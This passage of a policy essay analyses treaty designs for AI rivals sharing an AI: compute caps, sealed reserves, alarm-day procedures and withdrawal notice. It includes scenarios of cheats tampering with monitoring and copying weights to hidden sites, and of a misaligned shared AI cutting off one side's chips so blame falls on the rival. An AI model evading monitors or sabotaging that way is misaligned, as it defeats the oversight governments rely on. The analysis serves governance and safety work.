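Taking several days to detect cheating could be too slow if an intelligence explosion took only a week or two. He describes how a cheat might tamper with the monitoring equipment, start its explosion in secret, and copy the improving weights to a hidden site as it went. Meanwhile it would prepare to defend its own data centres and to destroy its rival's as soon as the rival noticed. Even if the rival then destroyed the cheat's data centres, the cheat would have a head start in rebuilding. Millions of AI systems as capable as human experts could help it search for flaws in the monitoring, so he wants AIs everywhere to have safeguards against doing such work.

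Kokotajlo proposes publishing research logs as the work happens. An auditor who visits once a month gives a company a month to cheat, and may not recognise dangerous work. With public logs, rival companies and foreign governments could check every declared data centre continuously, and rivals would have an incentive to report what they found. This does not help if a cheater falsifies the logs, as Davidson expects it to try to do.

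The destruction also has to be fast, because the cheating side could otherwise disrupt its rival's armed forces, fly in troops to defend its data centres, or disable the mechanism that shuts down its chips. Banning each side from keeping military forces near its own data centres would help. The arrangement gets complicated once a third power can build advanced AI. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres might be within reach of China and others within reach of the United States. The United States would then need China's help to stop a European breakout, and could not stop China and Europe from breaking out together.

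Davidson worries most about whether a government would actually destroy data centres to punish cheating. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops a state from attacking, but here it stops the victim from punishing the cheat. A government whose cities have been destroyed also has little left to lose by retaliating, whereas one that catches a rival cheating on AI still has its entire economy to lose.

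Some invented numbers show how quickly the threat could weaken. Suppose that a successful breakout by its rival would cost a state 100 points, and that destroying the rival's data centres would remove only half the danger, because the rival has already copied its weights elsewhere. If the state would lose C points of its own economy in the exchange, it should press the button only if it thinks the chance of a successful breakout is above

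C ÷ (0.5 × 100).

The threshold is 10% when C is 5 and 40% when C is 20, and once C reaches 50 the state should never do it. Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be large at first and would rise as the economy came to depend on AI. The cost may also extend beyond the data centres. Davidson argues that a cheat with working chip factories and robots could soon rebuild, so its rivals would have to destroy those too, and by then they might be most of the physical economy. He adds that Nvidia persuaded the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and he expects far stronger lobbying against destroying everything.

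Kokotajlo replies that the economic cost ought to be high. He doesn't want governments threatening each other's data centres over tariffs, and thinks they would accept the cost to stop something that frightened them more. He accepts that the threat could fail. A new president who favoured AI might announce a path to safe superintelligence, and other governments might think it would probably be fine and decline to wreck their economies over a small risk. He would still prefer that world to the present one, because people would have had several extra years to study the problem. This is a fair reason to prefer Plan A to having no deal, but it doesn't show that the threat would deter anyone in that scenario.

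The defence is weaker for a misalignment alarm, because the evidence is likely to be ambiguous. A government that will act only if it thinks disaster is at least 40% likely will not act at 15%, and a state planning to cheat can predict that. Davidson suggests taking the decision away from people as the overhang grows, by having highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres when they detect a violation. But if two states had just begun to doubt an AI system they designed together, they would find it hard to trust another one with that job.

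Exposure can also make a false alarm worse, because a state whose data centres are beside its rival's army may decide to use them before it loses them. Friedman notes that vulnerability doesn't necessarily produce stability. Missile submarines make a crisis more stable because no first strike can destroy them.

The threat of a shutdown would be more believable if the chips started working again when the messages resumed, because a government could then shut down a suspicious site for a week without destroying anything. Both states could also withhold the messages to switch off the shared AI for testing, as long as the system that sent them was separate from that AI. Otherwise, a misaligned AI could cut off one side's computers and let that side blame the other.

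A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan complains that it describes the compute stalemate in great detail but barely covers how the two governments would make decisions together. This gap would be more serious if they shared an AI. If either could switch the system off alone, a nervous government could shut down the other country's hospitals.

### Scaling software first

Davidson prefers to freeze chips and scale software first, which would leave fewer chips to destroy but more software to steal. He proposes to reduce the leakage by improving security, favouring methods that work only on very large numbers of chips, and designing software and chips together so that the best software runs badly on any chips a covert project could get. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one commenter guessed that heavy restrictions on compute, with slower progress in algorithms, could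 gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, but he prefers growth in compute for several reasons. Governments can destroy a data centre but can't uninvent an algorithm. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are more likely than larger versions of familiar ones to break existing safety methods. Safe methods may also be inefficient. If the best way to keep a model's reasoning readable made it need ten times as much compute to run, growing compute could make up the difference in a year or two, while a fixed stock could do only a tenth of the work.

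The last argument also applies to a shared AI, since its owners might want to run a slower version that they could understand. But two states that already have the system they want have less need to develop more capable ones, which removes much of Plan A's reason for increasing compute. A fixed stock of chips, with some spare for safety, suits them better than it suits governments still working towards superintelligence.

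### Comparing the designs

| | Make rebuilding slow | Keep matched reserves | Leave capacity exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rebuilding time** | Years for a hidden project below the limits, but weeks or months for a state that leaves with its chips | Depends on the size of the reserves: about a year if each side has 44,000 chips that can train | Days or weeks until the rival acts, and after that only what the reserves allow |
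| **Equality between the sides** | Same rules for both, but hidden weights and know-how differ | Depends on the agreed ratio, and on know-how | Equal only if both can destroy the other's sites and would lose about as much |
| **Gain from moving first** | Small for an open project that others can stop in time, larger for a hidden one with no competitors | Small if reserves can run models but not train them, and large if one raid could destroy them | Small if the threat is believable, and large if the cheat expects its rival to hesitate |
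| **Most likely failure** | A state keeps hidden weights, or leaves openly with its chips | The parties disagree over the ratio, or inspections stop | Nobody carries out the threat, or somebody does so after a false alarm |

Slow rebuilding works best early, while AI chips are still scarce and the economy doesn't yet depend on them. It also needs governments that take misalignment seriously enough to enforce limits on themselves, and inspectors who can find hidden clusters well before those clusters produce anything.

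Matched reserves are more useful once both states rely on the shared AI for services they can't switch off. They suit rivals of similar strength, because a ratio that favours one side gives that side less reason to prevent a collapse. They are also the best of the three when an alarm is ambiguous, because both governments can open a reserve together instead of racing.

Leaving chips exposed makes sense when the shared AI needs so many of them that no cap or small reserve could contain the danger. It also requires that only two powers can break out, that both fear a misaligned AI more than an economic collapse, and that there is a way to stop the chips without destroying them. If a third country has a comparable programme, destroying the two rivals' compute would give that country the lead.

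Northland and Southland could set different rules for different chips. They might require each other's permission to run the shared AI's chips, keep a jointly sealed reserve that could run old models but not train new ones, and cap all other chips. Northland would still have its secret weights, and both countries would still have their engineers, so each state would have to decide how to respond if the other used what it still had.

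## Setting rules for the days after an alarm

Northland and Southland slid into a race partly because their treaty required them to report an alarm but set no rules for the days that followed. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, has a similar gap. A critic points to a scene set in 2031, in which a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi eventually accepts a ban if the United States does too. The critic asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis".

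One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose. The author thought governments that improvised with good information would still be better off than they are now, and offered to adopt a better procedure if someone proposed one. The critic doubts that one exists, because a rule that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and neither would want a third country to decide. Agreement may be easier years before an alarm, when neither side knows which of them will raise it.

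The procedure below is one suggestion for two states in Northland and Southland's position. Nobody has tried it, and the deadlines are judgements. It assumes the two states keep a jointly sealed reserve that can run old models but can't train new ones.

| Day | Rule |
|---|---|
| 0 | Either government may declare an alarm alone. So may any three of the shared AI's auditors, if they include someone from each country. They must submit a test that others can repeat. |
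| 1 | Both sides receive the test, the results and the exact version of the AI that produced them. A standstill begins, in which sealed chips stay sealed, nobody loads a stored model and nobody starts a training run. |
| 2 | Both sides take the shared AI off an agreed list of duties, such as weapons and treaty inspection. They open the joint reserve together to cover the work. |
| 2–7 | Inspectors check every declared site in both countries, and may enter any other site within 24 hours of asking. |
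| 2–21 | A joint team tests a copy of the shared AI that has no outside connections. |
| 21 | Both governments agree to return to normal, or rebuilding begins. |
| From 22 | Both sides rebuild in equal, visible steps. After each step they stop until both have passed the same checks. |

### Declaring an alarm

Harack warns that emergency powers shared between states can fail in two ways. A rival could use a shared off switch as a weapon, but if a few states could veto its use, it might never be used. The procedure therefore lets one government start a step on its own only if the step is mild, reversible and the same for both sides.

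Auditors can declare an alarm too because governments sometimes hide bad news. Harack's example is the Soviet attempt to keep the Chernobyl meltdown secret.

A declaration also needs a test that others can repeat, because somebody might fake an alarm. Finke points out that anyone who wanted to prolong an AI treaty could deliberately cause incidents, and a government that wanted to leave a shared AI could do the same. But the test can't be expected to prove misalignment. Plan A's critic notes that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a launch, whereas evidence of danger from AI would come from experts who often disagree. The parties could instead list abnormal results in advance, such as random noise making the AI better at safety research, and begin an inquiry if any of them appears.

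Sharing the evidence behind an alarm within a day reduces the incentive to move first. In the alarm game, Southland rebuilt partly because it suspected that Northland had seen something it hadn't. If both have the same evidence, neither has to guess what the other has seen. Sharing also gives a frightened government something it can lawfully do at once.

### Stopping completely

Schelling (2005), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, an essay first published in 1960, considered how enemies restrain themselves without a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 without a signed agreement or inspections. Each expected that if it resumed testing, the other would too, and Schelling thought this kind of expectation was the main sanction behind any arms control agreement. He and Morton Halperin developed the idea in their 1961 book *Strategy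 and Arms Control*, which counted informal, reciprocal restraint as a form of arms control.

Schelling also thought that such restraint lasted best when the limit was simple. Two governments can recognise a halt to all tests, but if each chooses which tests to give up, they are unlikely to choose the same ones.

A standstill should therefore be total. On day 5 of the hypothetical crisis, Southland opened only a tenth of its sealed chips, but a government that accepts a tenth will struggle to explain why a fifth is too many. A rule that no sealed chip gets any power leaves much less to argue about. It is also simple enough to keep if talks break down. If the joint commission can't meet, either government can announce that it will keep observing the standstill for as long as the other does.

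The standstill gives each side more reason to believe that the other is waiting, and it makes any exception stand out. It doesn't reduce the danger from the shared AI, so it has to be short, and the parties also need the reserve. Suppose that rebuilding is fast (s = 0 in the alarm game) and the expected harm from an unopposed AI is 1.5. A government should then wait only if it is at least 89% sure that its rival will wait too. If the reserve raises s to 2 and cuts the expected harm to 0.5, the government needs to be only 57% sure.

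### Inspecting the states and the system

Inspectors have to establish whether either state is rebuilding, and they can do this faster if they are already in both countries. Schelling wanted each side to post observers in the other's country before any crisis, because once one began there might be no time to choose, brief and train them. He also wanted governments to work out in advance how they would reassure each other and what proof they would demand. Northland and Southland could have agreed on power readings from the warehouses and a daily roll call of former model-builders, and Southland would then have known where the forty engineers had gone.

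Finding out whether the shared AI is safe will take longer. Harack describes a data centre in a neutral location, where both sides monitor the hardware, the staff and the security. Human assessors could study sensitive material inside but would send out only a yes or no on each question. Because they would remember what they saw, they might have to accept a ban on working for governments or AI companies, or even live in isolation for years. Much of this secrecy is unnecessary for a system that both states already own, but secrecy would still be useful if the tests revealed how one side's armed forces used the system.

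Finke considers letting a council of experts judge whether AI development is safe enough to resume. He expects governments to resist, because they might weigh the risks differently and would see the council as a limit on their sovereignty. Governments would find it easier to let experts answer narrower questions. The joint team could report whether laboratories in both countries got the same result and whether anyone had found an innocent explanation, and leave the governments to decide what to do.

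Joint tests lower the gain from moving first only if governments expect an answer soon. A state that expects the inquiry to take a year has little reason to wait for it.

### Returning to normal or rebuilding together

The evidence may still be ambiguous on day 21, so the parties need a default. Under the rule above, either party can insist on rebuilding, and a return to normal requires the consent of both. If each could veto rebuilding instead, a government convinced that the shared AI was dangerous would rebuild in secret or leave the settlement. But the rule also lets one nervous government end a settlement that the other wants to keep. The early steps of rebuilding should therefore be easy to reverse, and the joint team should keep testing, so that the parties can still stop rebuilding if a result clears the AI.

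In engineering, a "hold point" is a stage at which work stops until an inspector approves it. Both sides might begin by running old models on a tenth of their sealed chips. After the first hold point, each could train a small model with up to 10^24 operations, which would take 10,000 chips about three days and mainly show whether the teams and machines still worked. They would repeat the lost training run of 5 × 10^26 operations only after another hold point, with safety tests.

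Equal numbers of chips won't keep the sides level if one has better methods, so both could use the same training code. Each step would wait for the slower side, but for no more than perhaps thirty days, so that it couldn't stall indefinitely.

A state that broke away at a hold point would gain only the time its rival needed to notice and restart. With inspectors beside the machines, that might be three days, compared with ten weeks in the earlier example, where detection took six weeks and the decision took four. The arrangement does not protect against hidden chips and weights. Otherwise, it is Schelling's crash rearmament agreement with the terms settled in advance.

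Punishing a state that breaks the rules is harder. *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by George Perkovich and James Acton, treats the Security Council veto as a central problem for enforcement because a permanent member could block action against itself. Two states that share an AI are in much the same position. But they can agree beforehand on a release that lets one state move to the next step immediately if inspectors report a breach by the other, or if the other shuts them out. The release would work without a vote, as the snapback clause in the Iran deal did.

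### How much notice a state should give before leaving

A state may want to leave the treaty altogether. Finke surveyed agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none set criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their exit provisions mostly cover a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. Several let a state withdraw over "extraordinary events" that have jeopardised its supreme interests. A misalignment alarm would almost certainly qualify, so a treaty that copied this clause would let a government withdraw without going through the inspection.

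Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state must give three months' notice before withdrawing, though Finke's appendix lists six. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, required six months. Finke recommends four months for an AI agreement, which is shorter than the notice period in about 70% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study.

His reason is that a country outside the treaty could obtain enough chips to match the signatories and start building a data centre. The fastest construction so far took about four months, so a signatory with a longer notice period could fall behind before it was free to respond. Four months is therefore roughly the longest notice period a signatory could safely accept. When the threat is the other signatory, the notice also has to be long enough for that state to get ready.

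Suppose Northland gives four months' notice on day 0. Until day 120, both states may prepare by gathering data and reassembling teams, but neither may load an old model or train a new one. Southland takes four weeks to decide what to do and 60 days to prepare, so it is ready on day 88. Each state has 100,000 chips, on which the old training run takes 165 days.

| What happens during the notice period | Northland's model is ready | Southland's model is ready | Northland's lead |
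|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the rules | Day 285 | Day 285 | None |
| Both keep the rules, but Southland's inexperienced team needs a year to prepare | Day 285 | Day 558 | 273 days |
| Northland secretly starts training on day 0 | Day 165 | Day 285 | 120 days |
| Northland secretly loads hidden weights on day 0 | About day 7 | Day 285 | 278 days |

If each state has a million chips, training takes only 17 days and the lead from hidden weights falls to 130 days, but the leads in the first three rows don't change. In the slowest cases, both states would have to spend years building data centres, so four months makes little difference.

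A state that gives notice gets a head start if it can rebuild unseen while its rival still has to wait. If Northland trains from day 0 and Southland obeys the rules, Northland's lead equals the notice period, which would be about 90 days under the Non-Proliferation Treaty's terms and 180 under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty's. A longer period gives an honest rival more time to prepare but also lengthens a cheat's lead. Three months would leave Southland only two days to spare in its preparations, and four months would leave 32.

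Inspections and the release clause therefore have to stay in force until the notice expires. Even if inspectors catch Northland on day 14 and release Southland from its duty to wait, Southland can't start training until it is ready on day 88, so Northland still has an 88-day lead. Regular joint rebuilding exercises would shorten Southland's preparation. No notice period protects against hidden weights, so Southland would still need the reserve.

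North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows why the wording of a withdrawal clause matters. It gave notice in 1993 and suspended its withdrawal a day before it took effect. In 2003 it announced it was leaving and claimed it needed to give only one more day's notice. Many governments still don't accept that withdrawal. An AI treaty should restart the notice period whenever a state suspends its withdrawal. It could also keep a state bound until the joint inspection has reported, much as the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons keeps a withdrawing state bound while it is at war.

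### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

No two governments have a procedure like this for AI, but at their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that the United States and China would set up a channel for reporting incidents. That week, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. The leaders agreed to continue it in November.

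Many details were still open when the two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes investor Stephen Wu asking whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an intrusion using AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. Researcher Christopher LaRoche said the channel would have to handle cases such as one country's AI agents getting into the other's sensitive infrastructure. It is unclear how either government would then show that it had not ordered an attack.

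US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a direct alert channel for serious incidents and an exchange of testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump later announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. Neither government appears to have said that the channel is working.

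Bessent also said that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Unwritten restraint can work, as Schelling argued, but his examples were mostly things the other side could observe, such as where bombers flew. Neither government can easily see whether a person or a machine made the other's military decisions.

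A working channel would cover only the first day of the procedure. It would let one government warn the other but would not settle what either should do next.

### How the rules could fail

A commission with a deadline may still fail to decide anything. The two leaders would then end up bargaining by telephone, and the critic's complaint about Plan A would apply to this procedure too. Governments could see this problem in practice alarms, before any crisis. If the practice alarms end with officials calling their capitals for instructions, or if the commission keeps extending the 21-day deadline, governments should not expect the procedure to work in a real crisis.

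Officials may also explain the alarm away, as the committee in *AI 2027* did when it voted to keep using a suspect model. A shared AI makes this more likely because both governments depend on it. Rivals normally have a reason to expose each other's mistakes, but these two might both prefer the same comforting explanation.

The parties could plant known faults in copies of the AI, then count how many the auditors find and how many of those are reported to both governments. If auditors find nine faults and the governments hear about three, somebody is suppressing the results. It is also a sign of suppression when officials rerun a test until it passes or raise the standard of evidence after seeing the results.

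The most dangerous failure is a standstill that only one side observes. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, starting a long series that it had clearly prepared in advance. The United States carried out small underground tests within about two weeks, but it did not begin a large atmospheric series until the following April. President Kennedy said afterwards that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

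In an AI crisis, the warning signs would be electricity use at a warehouse that should be idle, model-builders missing from the roll call, or inspectors waiting at a locked gate. Each could have an innocent explanation. In the hypothetical crisis, Southland shut out the inspectors to protect its chips, not because it had started rebuilding. The treaty should treat any lockout of more than 24 hours as a breach, whatever the reason. A state that feared an attack on its warehouses could still scatter its chips, but only if it let the inspectors travel with them.
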